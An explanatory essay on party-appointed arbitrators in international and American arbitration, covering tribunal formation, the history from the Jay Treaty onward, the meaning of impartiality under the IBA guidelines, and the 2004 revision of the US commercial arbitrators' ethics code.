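# Party-appointed arbitrators and whether a decision-maker chosen by one side can be neutral

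## What is a party-appointed arbitrator, and why do disputants choose their own judges?

A party-appointed arbitrator is a member of an arbitral tribunal whom one side of a dispute chooses without needing the other's consent. The other side usually appoints one too, and the two sit with a third, presiding arbitrator. Lawyers call this body a tripartite tribunal and each side's choice a unilateral appointment. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, describes the tripartite tribunal as the norm in international arbitration today. The rules of nearly all the major arbitral institutions let the parties appoint arbitrators.

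In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have it decided by people of their choosing instead of a court. They promise in advance to obey the decision, which lawyers call the award. That promise separates arbitration from mediation, where a go-between can only suggest terms.

Arbitration starts from the parties' consent. Many countries have based their arbitration statutes on the Model Law published by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2008). Under it, parties can agree to arbitrate a dispute they already have or one that may arise later, and they often do so in a contract clause, long before any dispute arises. If one side then goes to court and the other objects in time, the court must send them to arbitration unless the agreement is void or unworkable.

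The losing party has very few grounds for challenging an award. Under the Model Law, a court can set an award aside if the arbitration agreement was invalid, if a party had no proper notice or no chance to present its case, if the tribunal decided something it wasn't asked to decide, or if the tribunal wasn't formed in the way the parties had agreed. A court can also set an award aside if the law does not allow that kind of dispute to be arbitrated, or if the award conflicts with the country's public policy. An award will stand even if the tribunal misread the contract or believed the wrong witness, and courts in other countries will enforce it, subject to much the same exceptions. Because the parties can't appeal to correct such mistakes, it matters a great deal to them who the three arbitrators are.

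### How a tribunal comes together

In a hypothetical case, Halvorsen, a Norwegian manufacturer, sells four harbour cranes to Costa Verde, a Peruvian port operator, for $40 million. Two of the cranes break down within a year. Costa Verde blames bad welding and withholds the last instalment of $12 million. Halvorsen blames poor maintenance and demands payment. When they signed the contract, neither company wanted to risk a dispute in the other's home courts, so they agreed to send disputes to three arbitrators under the Arbitration Rules of UNCITRAL (2021), a ready-made procedure that parties can adopt with one sentence in a contract.

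Halvorsen opens the case by sending Costa Verde a notice of arbitration and names Dahl, a Norwegian lawyer, as its arbitrator. Costa Verde has 30 days to answer, and the rules in UNCITRAL (2013) let it name its own arbitrator in that answer. It picks Rojas, a former judge from Lima. Neither company needs the other's approval. Rogers notes that in most countries a party may appoint almost anyone, including people who are not lawyers and have never arbitrated, if the person has no improper conflict of interest.

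Dahl and Rojas now look for a third member to preside, a step that arbitrators sometimes take after consulting the parties. They choose Tan, partly because she is from Singapore. UNCITRAL's *Report of the Secretary General* (1975) already described draft rules that required a presiding arbitrator to come from a country other than the parties' own. Under such a rule, Dahl can still be Norwegian and Rojas Peruvian, like the companies that appointed them, because neither of them presides.

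Many of these rules deal with parties who refuse to cooperate. Suppose Costa Verde ignores the notice, hoping that the tribunal cannot sit without a second arbitrator. Thirty days after telling Costa Verde about Dahl, Halvorsen can ask an appointing authority, an institution or official that names arbitrators in place of the parties, to fill the second seat. If the contract names no such authority, Halvorsen can ask the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague to designate one, according to the PCA's *UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules* page. The appointing authority also picks the presiding arbitrator if Dahl and Rojas do not agree on one within 30 days.

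If the parties adopted no arbitration rules, the Model Law lets a national court appoint an arbitrator, and nobody can appeal its choice. The court must consider what is likely to produce an independent and impartial arbitrator. When it appoints the third arbitrator, it must also consider the advantage of choosing someone with a nationality different from the parties'.

Appointing arbitrators is harder when there are more than two parties. Had Halvorsen brought its claim against both Costa Verde and the port's owner, those two would have had to share one appointment. If they could not agree, the tribunal might never form, and any party could ask for outside help. ICSID's *Number of Arbitrators and Method of Appointment*, a guide from the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, explains that if the centre's Secretary-General is the one asked, he or she may revoke the appointments already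 made and name all three members afresh. Halvorsen would then lose Dahl even though it had not caused the deadlock.

Today the two sides usually pay equal deposits towards the tribunal's costs, and all three arbitrators draw their fees from that shared fund. The tribunal decides in its award who finally bears the costs. So Costa Verde does not pay Rojas directly, although she has the work because Costa Verde chose her.

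The companies exchange written arguments and evidence, and each must receive whatever the other gives the tribunal. After a hearing, the three arbitrators deliberate in private and vote, and a majority normally decides. If Dahl and Tan find that Costa Verde owes $9 million and Rojas disagrees, the tribunal issues a written award with reasons, and Costa Verde must pay. Rojas cannot block the result by refusing to sign, because two signatures are enough if the award explains why the third is missing.

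Real cases like this are common. The International Chamber of Commerce in Paris, the most heavily used arbitral institution, received 881 new cases in 2025, according to the law firm Luther's guide *The 2026 ICC Arbitration Rules take effect*. Institutions appoint arbitrators in only about a quarter of cases, according to Rogers, mostly when a party has defaulted or the two sides could not agree on a name.

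### From the Jay Treaty to investment treaties

Merchants were arbitrating before nation-states existed. Veeder (2020), in *Inter-State Arbitration*, traces modern arbitration between states to two traditions. Merchants took their disputes to an impartial tribunal they had chosen, and rulers asked a prince or a pope to settle disputes that might otherwise have ended in war. The best-documented early experiments in letting each side appoint its own arbitrators come from a century of diplomatic disputes between Britain and the United States.

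The 1794 *Treaty of Amity Commerce and Navigation* between Britain and the United States, known as the Jay Treaty, sent three disputes to separate commissions. One commission had to decide which river the 1783 peace treaty meant by the "St Croix", which formed part of the border. Each government named a commissioner, and those two had to agree on a third or draw lots between two candidates. All three swore to decide impartially. King and Graham (1996) recount in *Origins of Modern International Arbitration* that the British and American commissioners agreed within about a week on a second American, Egbert Benson. All three signed the decision in 1798.

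The commission on debts that Americans owed to British merchants had two members from each side, who could not agree on a fifth. They drew lots, and Britain's candidate won. The three British members then outvoted the two Americans on whether creditors had to try the American courts first, and the Americans walked out. Because the treaty required at least one commissioner from each side to be present, the walkout arguably left the rest unable to decide anything further. The United States eventually paid a lump sum of $2,664,000 to settle the matter. On the third commission, which dealt with seized ships, an American, the painter John Trumbull, won the draw. That commission also had deadlocks, but it overcame them and made 536 awards.

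Veeder regards the Jay commissioners as representatives of their governments and calls the process arbitration "by arbitrators in name only". That description fits the debts commission well enough, but it seems a little unfair to the river commission, whose British member signed a decision with two Americans.

After the War of 1812, Britain and the United States tried commissions without a third member. Each government named one commissioner, and if the two disagreed, the question would go to a friendly foreign ruler. This worked for some islands in Passamaquoddy Bay. On the north-eastern boundary, the commissioners disagreed and the King of the Netherlands proposed a compromise, but the US Senate rejected it and the boundary stayed unsettled until 1842.

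A dispute from the American Civil War led to a better design. The United States accused Britain of breaching its neutrality by letting the Confederacy obtain warships from British yards, including the *Alabama*, which attacked Union shipping. Britain at first refused to arbitrate because the charge concerned its honour. The *Treaty between the United States and Great Britain* of 1871, usually called the Treaty of Washington, overcame this objection by creating a tribunal of five. Each government named one arbitrator, and the King of Italy, the President of Switzerland and the Emperor of Brazil named one each. The parties' appointees were a minority, so neither a lucky draw nor a walkout by one side could decide the outcome.

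Britain appointed its most senior judge, Sir Alexander Cockburn, Lord Chief Justice of England. The London Gazette's *Decision and Award* of 1872 lists him alongside Charles Francis Adams, the arbitrator appointed by the United States. The tribunal unanimously found Britain responsible for the damage the *Alabama* had done, but was divided on some of the other ships, and it awarded the United States $15.5 million. Cockburn refused to sign, read out a statement of his reasons and hurried from the hall without speaking to his colleagues. The treaty required signatures only from the arbitrators who agreed, and Britain paid the award in full the next year. Britain also paid Cockburn, because the treaty made each government responsible for paying the arbitrator it had appointed.

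Veeder thought the British seat was worth having even though its occupant lost. In a lecture that Rogers quotes, he argued that without the right to appoint arbitrators, even a minority of the five, the two countries would have had no treaty and no award.

Within a few years lawyers were treating appointment by each side as the default. The Institut de Droit International's *Arbitral Procedure* (1875), a set of draft rules from an association of international lawyers, provided that unless states agreed otherwise, each would choose one arbitrator and those two would choose a third. The 1899 Hague peace conference put a similar scheme into a treaty open to many states. The *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* describes arbitration as a way for states to have their quarrels decided lawfully by judges they have picked themselves. It created the Permanent Court of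 Arbitration, which despite its name was a secretariat and a list of potential arbitrators. By default, each disputing state picked two people from the list, and the four chose an umpire. The states also split the tribunal's expenses equally, a change from the earlier arrangement in which Britain had paid Cockburn.

The practice spread from there. The International Court of Justice, like its predecessor, lets a state with no judge of its nationality on the bench name one for the case. In commerce, UNCITRAL's 1976 rules and 1985 Model Law made it standard for each side to appoint one member of a three-member tribunal. Investment arbitration, in which a foreign investor brings a claim against a state, usually under a treaty, also adopted the practice. Brower and Rosenberg's *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale* lists instruments that give parties this right, including the first bilateral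 investment treaty, between Germany and Pakistan in 1959. It also lists a 1963 treaty between the Netherlands and Tunisia, which was among the first to let investors themselves arbitrate against a state.

### What the parties were after

Party appointment was originally meant to keep bias out. A company that arbitrates abroad mostly wants to avoid its opponent's national courts, and a state that arbitrates gives up some of its sovereign power to decide for itself. In Rogers's account, letting each side appoint someone of its own nationality or legal culture meant that no nationality would dominate the tribunal or be shut out of it. On this view, Rojas is there so that someone on the tribunal knows how a Peruvian port operates and how a Peruvian lawyer would read a maintenance clause.

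Parties today also value the choice because it gives them confidence. Rogers cites a 2017 survey by the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner in which 79% of respondents felt that appointing an arbitrator gave a party more confidence in the process. Two-thirds wanted to keep the practice, and only 7% had a lot of confidence in institutions to make good appointments instead. But a party might well feel confident because it expects its appointee to be sympathetic. Brower and Rosenberg offer the more respectable reason that people who helped to create the tribunal are more likely to accept its award when they lose. That has some value in a system with no appeal, although critics who want to abolish the practice think its harms outweigh this benefit.

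In the crane dispute, it is the job of Costa Verde's lawyers to look for an arbitrator who seems likely to find their client's argument persuasive, and Halvorsen's lawyers do the same. Yet, as Brower and Rosenberg themselves stress, all the major international rules require every arbitrator to be independent and impartial, including those picked by a single party. Costa Verde chose Rojas in the hope that she would lean its way, but she must not let the appointment sway her. Rogers points out that impartiality is nearly the only limit the law places on a party's choice, so if the choosing itself makes impartiality impossible, the objection would seem to be "a devastating blow".

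## What does it mean for a decision-maker to be neutral?

Whether Costa Verde's choice of Rojas compromises her impartiality depends on what impartiality is. In everyday speech, the word "neutral" covers several things that arbitration lawyers distinguish. An independent arbitrator has no financial, employment, family or similar connection with a party. Impartiality is a state of mind in which the arbitrator does not favour a party for reasons unrelated to the merits. A predisposition is a general outlook on the law or on a type of claim that makes one side's argument more welcome before the case begins. An arbitrator can have any one of these without the others, as a few changes to the crane dispute will show.

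### A friend, a stranger and a scholar

Suppose Rojas has been a close friend of Costa Verde's managing director since university. She is not independent, but she may still be impartial if she reads the welding reports as she would in a dispute between strangers and finds against her friend's company when the evidence points that way. People do manage this, but an observer could not be sure that she had.

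In this version, Dahl has never met anyone from either company and owns no shares in them, so he is entirely independent. But he should not be deciding the case, because he believes that Peruvian companies lie about maintenance and no inspection log will change his mind.

Suppose Halvorsen instead appoints Lindqvist, a professor with no ties to either side. The contract does not say who must prove what caused the breakdowns. Ten years ago, Lindqvist published an article arguing that a buyer who withholds payment must prove the defect existed on delivery. That view helps Halvorsen, whose lawyers have read the article. Lindqvist has a predisposition, but she would apply her rule just as readily if the seller were Peruvian and the buyer Norwegian. She may also give up the rule if Costa Verde's lawyers find a flaw in her reasoning.

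The philosopher Bernard Gert, on whom Rogers draws, gave a definition of impartiality that captures the difference. Roughly, a person acts impartially towards the members of a group if which of them gains or loses does not affect what the person does. If the two companies swapped roles, Lindqvist's view would help Costa Verde, but Dahl would still disbelieve the Peruvians. Gert's test seems a little too easy to pass, though. An arbitrator convinced that every buyer with an unpaid bill is lying would pass it, because he would disbelieve Halvorsen too if Halvorsen were the buyer, yet he would give no buyer a fair hearing. So impartiality must also include some willingness to change one's mind in response to evidence and arguments.

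### What the legal texts test

No court can know what an arbitrator is thinking, so the tests in the main legal texts mostly depend on how an outsider would see the facts. Under article 12 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, a person approached about an appointment must disclose any circumstances likely to raise "justifiable doubts as to his impartiality or independence". If such circumstances exist, a party can challenge the arbitrator without proving actual bias. The United Nations commentary on the 1985 draft explains that a general formula seemed better than a list of every forbidden connection, and that an arbitrator's own actions and statements may also raise such doubts.

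A party can't challenge its own appointee over something it already knew when it made the appointment. Costa Verde knew it was appointing its director's friend, so it can't object to the friendship once the case starts going badly, though Halvorsen still can.

The Model Law does not define justifiable doubts. The International Bar Association, a worldwide lawyers' organisation, offers a definition in guidelines that many arbitrators consult, although they are not binding law. In the current version, IBA (2024), doubts are justifiable if a reasonable third person who knew the facts would think that something other than "the merits of the case as presented by the parties" was likely to influence the arbitrator. The words "as presented by the parties" mean that the test also covers an arbitrator who made up his mind before hearing anyone, even if he has nothing against either company.

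The guidelines also include one test of the arbitrator's actual state of mind. Arbitrators who have any doubt about their ability to be impartial must decline the appointment or resign. Only the arbitrator can apply this test, and Dahl would pass it because he thinks he is simply well informed about Peru.

What an arbitrator must disclose depends on the parties' point of view rather than a reasonable outsider's. Under the IBA Guidelines, reproduced in full in Aceris Law's *Comparison of 2014 and 2024 IBA Guidelines* (2024), an arbitrator must disclose anything that may raise doubts "in the eyes of the parties". Rojas therefore has to disclose her friendship with the managing director. If Halvorsen does not object within 30 days, it loses the right to do so. If it does object, she must step down only if a reasonable outsider would doubt her. For more serious ties, such as a close family relationship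 with a party's director, an arbitrator can serve only if all parties know of the tie and expressly agree. A party's director, or anyone with a significant financial stake in the outcome, may not serve even if the parties agree. These rules apply equally to party-appointed and presiding arbitrators. *Arbitration Ethics*, a chapter for practitioners, similarly states that parties often waive a strict interpretation of independence but may not waive impartiality.

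Article 14(1) of the ICSID Convention, the 1965 treaty behind the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, requires arbitrators "who may be relied upon to exercise independent judgment". *Three Approaches to Challenges of ICSID Arbitrators for Manifest Lack of Reliability* explains that a party that wants to remove an arbitrator must show, under article 57, a manifest lack of the required qualities. The people who rule on challenges have disagreed about whether this refers to the arbitrator's actual reliability or to how reliable the arbitrator looks. In *Amco Asia* they demanded strict proof, while in *Vivendi* they asked whether the facts raised reasonable doubts. Later decisions have cited one standard, the other or both.

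### Actual and apparent bias

National courts have disagreed over how to word the test for bias. *Systemic Bias and the Institution of International Arbitration* (Brekoulakis, 2013) lists the rival formulas, including a "reasonable suspicion" of bias, a "real danger" of it and a "real possibility". All of them concern apparent bias. Practitioners tend to leave subconscious and cultural bias out of the law because it is hard to prove. In *Locabail*, the English Court of Appeal held as a matter of principle that the law "does not countenance the questioning of a judge" about outside influences on his mind.

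In an English case described by the law firm Akin Gump, an arbitrator had 25 appointments linked to Knowles, one of the parties. He had not disclosed his earlier cases involving Knowles, and when the other side asked about them he was reluctant to answer and often let Knowles reply for him. On these facts, Mr Justice Hamblen found a real possibility of bias, without having to establish that the arbitrator had actually favoured Knowles.

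A test of appearances will sometimes remove a party's friend who would have judged fairly, and it will usually miss a prejudiced arbitrator whose CV shows no sign of bias. It also affects how lawyers choose arbitrators. In a 1987 article, *Ethics of the International Arbitrator*, the arbitrator Martin Hunter wrote that he wanted a party's nominee to have "the maximum predisposition towards my client" and as little appearance of bias as possible. Rogers, who traces the often-repeated line to that article, notes that Hunter was criticized for it and reportedly tried to retract it. Still, the line describes the incentives well, because if the law tests for the appearance of bias, a lawyer who wants a sympathetic arbitrator will look for one whose sympathy is hard to detect.

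### When do prior views disqualify?

Hunter's remark leaves open how much predisposition is acceptable. In 1998, Doak Bishop and Lucy Reed accepted general sympathy for the appointing party but not positive bias towards it. Their article predates the first IBA guidelines, and Wolters Kluwer's *Interviewing Prospective Arbitrators* still cites it for advice on choosing arbitrators. *Arbitration Ethics* makes much the same distinction, stating that a party can and should hope for an arbitrator whose similar economic, political, cultural or legal background creates a general sympathy for the party or some aspect of its case, so long as that arbitrator is impartial.

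Rojas may know from experience why a busy Peruvian port postpones an inspection, but she must not excuse the delay because the port is Costa Verde's. Sympathy for "some aspect" of a party's case is easier to defend than sympathy for the party. If the companies exchanged roles, Rojas's understanding of ports would help Halvorsen, but a fondness for Costa Verde would not. It is difficult to see how an arbitrator with such a fondness could remain impartial without putting it aside.

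Views on a legal question raise what lawyers call an issue conflict. Under the IBA guidelines, what an arbitrator must do depends on how closely the view relates to the dispute. Lindqvist does not have to disclose her article, because it deals with a general legal question and does not focus on the case. If she were also counsel in another dispute that raised the same question about proof, she might have to disclose that. If she had argued publicly that Halvorsen should win, in a paper or on social media, she would have to disclose it, and Costa Verde could then challenge her. If she had advised Halvorsen on the dispute itself, she could sit only with both companies' express consent.

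According to Cleary Gottlieb's *International Bar Association Publishes Revisions to Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest*, practitioners surveyed before the 2024 revision named issue conflicts as one of the areas that needed changes. The revised guidelines still exempt general legal opinions. There are good reasons for this. People who know a field well have usually formed opinions about it, and excluding them would favour candidates who had never thought about the question. Costa Verde's lawyers can also read a published opinion and argue against it.

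This approach is weak because it sorts opinions by subject and ignores how firmly an arbitrator holds them. A professor who wrote one article gets the same exemption as a professor who has built her career on the same thesis. The IBA's general standards take priority over its lists of examples, so Costa Verde could still argue that a reasonable outsider would doubt the second professor's ability to listen. Costa Verde would probably struggle to win that argument, because the exemption assumes that such opinions create no appearance of a conflict.

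### Rogers's argument from indeterminacy

Rogers thinks that the usual talk of impartiality sets a standard nobody can meet. Her argument starts from Legal Realism, an American movement that developed in the 1920s. Legal Realists hold that law is often indeterminate, meaning that the rules leave more than one defensible answer. Judges then have to choose, and they draw on their backgrounds and ideals to do so. In the crane dispute, good lawyers could defend either answer on who must prove the cause of the breakdowns. Rogers takes ordinary behaviour as evidence that everyone already knows this. Litigants would not shop around for a favourable court, and American senators would not fight over judges, if applying law to facts always produced the same result.

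If every decision-maker leans somehow, Lindqvist's leaning is no objection to her, because her replacement would lean too. On this account, the important questions are which leanings are legitimate, who decides that, and how to enforce the limits. In a democracy, the constitution and the process for appointing judges settle who decides. An international tribunal has no such system and no shared legal culture, so Rogers would leave the choice to the parties. An American arbitrator is used to extensive document production and a Brazilian is not, and neither's idea of a fair procedure is the neutral one. A company that needs its opponent's documents might appoint the American, while one with embarrassing files might prefer the Brazilian.

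Rogers adapts another example from the legal scholar Won Kidane. Two European arbitrators are inclined to disbelieve a witness because the witness called an identity card yellow, while the written pleadings described it as orange. A colleague from Africa can tell them that "yellow" also covers orange in many African cultures. Without that explanation, the Europeans could misjudge the witness even if they had no ties to either party and no ill will.

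Rogers also takes from Gert the idea that impartiality varies with a person's role. A professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee owes impartiality to both her children and the candidates, but she should care for her children regardless of merit and choose between candidates on merit. Rogers argues that a party-appointed arbitrator's duty can likewise differ in kind from the presiding arbitrator's without being inferior. She still condemns arbitrators who leak the tribunal's deliberations or arrange procedural advantages for the side that appointed them, and she rejects the openly partisan arbitrators whom American practice long accepted.

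### Chosen leanings and accidental ones

Litigants don't normally get to choose which way their judge leans, even though all judges lean. Suppose half the world's qualified arbitrators share Lindqvist's view on proof and half reject it. If an institution draws a name by lot, Halvorsen has an even chance of getting an arbitrator who agrees with it. If Halvorsen chooses, it can be almost certain of getting one. Either way, Lindqvist may pass Gert's test, because which company benefits has no effect on what she thinks about proof. But if Halvorsen chose her, she is on the tribunal because her view helps Halvorsen. She can be impartial even though she was appointed for a partial reason, and the indeterminacy of law doesn't remove that reason.

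Shany (2008), in *Squaring the Circle? Independence and Impartiality of Party-Appointed Adjudicators*, finds party appointment inherently incompatible with the ordinary principles of independence and impartiality for international judges. In a passage that Rogers quotes, he says the system sacrifices some of both in return for the parties' confidence. Shany therefore thinks party appointment reduces impartiality, while Rogers sees impartiality of a different kind. Rogers's own example seems to support Shany. The professor owes different duties to her children and to the job candidates, but no candidate put her on the committee. If one applicant could name a member, the other applicants would not be much reassured to hear that this member had a special role.

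Rogers's comparisons with courts also leave out some differences. Senators who choose judges for their views mostly don't know whose cases those judges will hear, whereas Halvorsen chooses Lindqvist for one case, after reading the contract. Rogers also compares party appointment to American jury selection, where each side can strike a few jurors without giving a reason. But strikes remove the jurors a party fears most and tend to leave those in the middle, while an appointment brings in the person the party likes best.

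Rogers has a better answer, that both sides choose. Costa Verde can appoint somebody who has written against Lindqvist's view, so neither company is stuck with a tribunal that only its opponent shaped. This is an advantage over forum shopping in the courts, where often only one side gets its preferred judge. Letting both sides choose can balance the tribunal as a whole, but neither appointee is neutral individually, and this balance depends on both companies being about equally good at finding the right person. A lottery has problems too, because Halvorsen's even chance depended on an evenly split pool. If four-fifths of the names on an institution's list came from one legal culture and shared its view on proof, most draws would select someone with that view.

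Even so, indeterminacy can excuse only some leanings. It explains why Lindqvist has to bring some view about proof to the case, but not why an arbitrator would want to please the company that appointed her, because gratitude and the hope of another appointment are not views about law or evidence. Rogers's position on this motive is not entirely clear. When she defends appointees as a check on complacent majorities, she counts even an incentive to please the appointing party as useful, because it gives them a real reason to object. Yet she also condemns dissents that an arbitrator writes solely to appease that party. A view about proof and a wish to please the appointing party can also favor different sides. If Halvorsen had been the buyer and still appointed Lindqvist, her view on proof would count against Halvorsen, while an arbitrator who wanted to please Halvorsen would still look for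 a way to side with it.

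## Why did American practice accept partisan arbitrators, and what changed in 2004?

In disputes between American parties, lawyers long accepted that an arbitrator might want to help the side that had appointed him. Each side named a supporter, and only the third arbitrator had to be neutral. *Is Three A Crowd?*, by McLean and Wilson, lists "umpire", "chair" and "neutral" as names for the third arbitrator, and the name "neutral" implies that the other two were not expected to be neutral.

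If both companies in the crane dispute had been American and had gone to arbitration in 1990, each company's appointee could have started out hoping that company would win, and could have discussed the case with its lawyers throughout. The profession's code of ethics allowed this, provided the appointees announced that they would be having these conversations.

Americans sometimes expected the arbitrators they chose to be impartial. Byrne's *A New Code of Ethics for Commercial Arbitrators* (2003) quotes George Washington's will, which sent any dispute over his estate to three "impartial and intelligent men", two of them chosen by the disputants. But Americans disagreed about what an arbitrator was. Byrne describes a 1927 *Harvard Law Review* article in which Nathan Isaacs contrasted a "legalistic" view, that arbitrators are like judges, with a "realistic" view, common among businesspeople,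 that they are the parties' agents. Being an agent would make it acceptable for an arbitrator to favour the party who hired him. A Tennessee judge had insisted in 1844 that an arbitrator "is not an agent", while Pennsylvania's chief justice thought that an award got its force from the arbitrator's role as an agent.

Partisan arbitrators also had a practical use, because a lone arbitrator might not understand a party's position. An appointee could explain the technical points and make sure the third member did not overlook the best parts of the party's case. In a 1962 dispute between medical groups and a health insurance plan, New York's highest court said that the right to choose an arbitrator would be worth little if parties could choose only neutrals.

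Statutes and arbitration rules also accepted partisan arbitrators. The older Uniform Arbitration Act, a model for state laws, let a court set aside an award for evident partiality only if the partial arbitrator was "appointed as a neutral", according to an official comment published by the Maine Legislature. According to *Ensuring the Neutrality Of Arbitrators In International Arbitrations*, a commercial rule of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers arbitrations and keeps lists of arbitrators, arguably did not require neutrality from anyone "selected unilaterally by one party". The AAA's *Arbitration Rules* for labour disputes more explicitly exempted such arbitrators from disqualification unless the parties agreed otherwise.

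### The code of 1977

Commercial arbitrators had no written code of ethics until 1977. Byrne traces the first one to a complaint from about 1971. During an arbitration, a prominent lawyer's client discovered that the other side had hired the arbitrator's law firm for an unrelated matter. The lawyer asked Judge Howard Holtzmann, who chaired the AAA's executive committee, for a copy of the code of ethics, and Holtzmann told him there wasn't one.

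The AAA and the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, then set up a joint committee under Holtzmann. It sent a questionnaire to 39,000 people and received more than 12,000 replies. The committee wanted to record what practitioners already considered ethical, which partly explains why the result allowed partisan arbitrators.

*The Code of Ethics for Arbitrators in Commercial Disputes* (1977) made partisan appointees the default. Its last section, Canon VII, treated the two party-appointed arbitrators as "nonneutral" unless both parties told the arbitrators otherwise, or the contract, the arbitration rules or the law required neutrality.

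A non-neutral arbitrator could be inclined to decide for the party that appointed him. He could talk to that party about any aspect of the case once he had told everyone he meant to, and he did not have to reveal what they discussed. He could describe his ties to the party in less detail than the third member had to, and he could stay on even if the other side asked him to withdraw. The code also exempted payments from his own side from its standards on pay, including the one against bargaining with a party over the fee.

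He still could not stall the proceedings, harass a party or witness, knowingly mislead the other arbitrators or leak their deliberations. He also had to decide "justly, exercising independent judgment", and it is not obvious how that duty fits with permission to favor the party that appointed him. The most plausible reading is that he could give his side every benefit of the doubt but could not vote for a claim he knew to be baseless. The code did not state this, though, and a breach would have been hard to prove against an arbitrator who voted for his own side every time.

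### How the old default caused trouble

The revision began with the code's rules on advertising. In the mid-1990s the AAA asked Robert Holtzman, a California lawyer (not Judge Holtzmann), to give promotional lectures on arbitration. He noticed that the code barred arbitrators from soliciting work, though many now did so. A committee spent 1995 to 1999 updating the parts on advertising and disclosure and expected the ABA to approve its draft easily. Instead, according to Byrne, the ABA's international law section sent it back with heavy criticism of the status of party appointees, which the committee had not changed.

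International lawyers were used to rules that require all three arbitrators to be impartial, and a growing number of commercial disputes were neither clearly domestic nor clearly international. Suppose Halvorsen had sold its cranes to a port in Georgia, with a contract that provided for arbitration in New York under the AAA's old commercial rules. Halvorsen appoints Dahl, who this time has no prejudices, keeps his distance from the company and reads the welding reports with an open mind. The port appoints someone who takes its side and telephones its lawyers every evening. Two partisan arbitrators might have balanced each other, but here only the port has a supporter on the tribunal, and only because the two sides had different ideas of what an arbitrator does.

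Under the 1977 code, everyone should have known from the start which kind of arbitrator they were dealing with, but the code made nobody responsible for finding out. Byrne also points out that it gave no guidance to party appointees who were meant to be neutral. For example, it expressly allowed non-neutrals to consult their parties about who should be the third arbitrator, but did not address whether neutral appointees could.

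American parties could also misjudge their own appointees. One lawyer told Byrne about an arbitrator who disliked the partisan role and asked witnesses questions whose answers hurt the party that had appointed him. The lawyer thought a shrewd non-neutral arbitrator would have avoided such questions. The lawyer may have been right, but the tribunal would then have known less about the case.

### What the 2004 code requires

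An ABA task force of seven reversed the presumption that party-appointed arbitrators were partisan. Meyerson and Townsend, who were members of the ABA and AAA delegations, write in *2004 Code of Ethics for Commercial Arbitrators Explained* that the AAA's executive committee approved the new text in September 2003 and the ABA's House of Delegates followed in February 2004. The drafters called it a revision partly out of respect for the courts' acceptance of the old code. Even so, Robert Holtzman (2009), in *The Role of Arbitrator Ethics*, calls the treatment of party appointees its "most radical departure" from the old code.

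The revised *Code of Ethics for Arbitrators in Commercial Disputes* took effect on 1 March 2004. It presumes that all three arbitrators are neutral, defined as independent and impartial. Its sponsors thought neutrality preferable in every case and generally essential in cases with international aspects, but they accepted that some American parties might want partisan arbitrators. The presumption therefore does not apply if the parties' agreement, the arbitration rules they have adopted or the applicable law provides otherwise.

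Canon IX requires each party-appointed arbitrator to find out, no later than the first meeting with the parties, whether the parties wanted neutrals, and to report the answer to the parties and the other arbitrators. Appointees start with the arbitration agreement, which may be written or oral, and the applicable rules and law. They may also consider whether the parties' past dealings, or a well-recognised custom in their trade, imply an agreement on the point. Appointees who conclude that the parties wanted partisans may act as partisans unless the parties, the institution or the tribunal decides otherwise, but those who cannot tell must act as neutrals.

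The reference to custom makes the 2004 reversal smaller than it looks. In a trade that has always used partisan arbitrators, an appointee can infer that the parties wanted them again, so the old default largely continues. Appointees also make the first ruling on their own status, and one who wants to help his side has a reason to decide that he may be partisan. The duty to report limits this problem because the other side learns of the decision early enough to object.

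Canon X allows non-neutral arbitrators to be predisposed towards the party that appointed them and towards deciding in its favour. They do not have to be impartial or independent, avoid relationships that suggest partiality, or withdraw when only the other side asks. They still must not stall, engage in harassment, or mislead the other arbitrators.

The revision also removed two of non-neutral arbitrators' old privileges. They must now disclose their ties in the same detail as other arbitrators, so that the other side knows how partial they may be, and they must follow the code's standards on fees. However, those standards allow even a neutral appointee to arrange his fee privately with the party that chose him.

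| | 1977 code | 2004 code |
|---|---|---|
| Party appointee's status if the parties are silent | Non-neutral | Neutral |
| What displaces that status | Notice from both parties, the contract, arbitration rules or law | The parties' agreement (which trade custom may imply), arbitration rules or law |
| Who must clear up doubts | Nobody in particular | Each party appointee, by the first meeting |
| Disclosure by non-neutrals | General nature and scope of their ties | The same detail as neutrals |
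| Non-neutral's private talks with the appointing party | Allowed after notice, but not about deliberations | The same, and not about an issue once the tribunal has it for decision |
| Stalling, harassment, misleading the other arbitrators | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) had already changed its commercial rules on 1 July 2003. Its *Commercial Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures Summary of Changes* (2003) attributes the change to the coming revision of the code and a trend in case law towards neutrality for all arbitrators. The new *Commercial Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2003) require party appointees to be impartial and independent unless the parties agree in writing to non-neutral appointees. This is stricter than the code, because custom alone cannot make an appointee non-neutral, and the rules prevail where the two conflict.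 The AAA can disqualify an arbitrator who does not meet the standard, and its decision is conclusive.

The version of these rules that applies is the one in force when a party files its claim. If two American companies signed a standard AAA clause in 1990, both expecting partisan arbitrators, they would have had neutral ones in a dispute that began in 2005, unless they had put their expectation in writing.

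### Abolition or consent

Some reformers wanted to abolish non-neutral arbitrators. The CPR Institute for Dispute Resolution, which publishes its own arbitration rules, convened a commission of more than fifty experts, who agreed that every arbitrator should behave as a neutral. Byrne reports that they thought the partisan system damaged arbitration's reputation and encouraged pressure tactics, such as arriving late to hearings, delaying the choice of the third arbitrator or threatening to resign over an unwelcome award. One commissioner had sworn never to chair such a panel again because he had to conduct one arbitration in the hearing room and another during deliberations.

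On the other side, the legal scholar Alan Rau argued that arbitration is first a matter of contract, so the only serious question about neutrality is what the parties understood and assumed when they made their agreement. If two companies both want partisans and know what they are getting, nobody has deceived anyone. Some lawyers also told Byrne that they are more willing to settle when the arbitrator their side appointed, whom they trust, explains what they will have to concede. They added that partisanship is self-limiting, because an appointee who defends a hopeless position loses credibility with the third arbitrator.

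Neither side had much evidence. The commission relied on its members' experience. The practical defence that Byrne collected came largely from three partners at one New York law firm who worked in reinsurance, where partisan panels are common. Their point about credibility also implies that if the third member stops listening to the other two, the parties are paying three people for one person's judgment, as one of the lawyers acknowledged.

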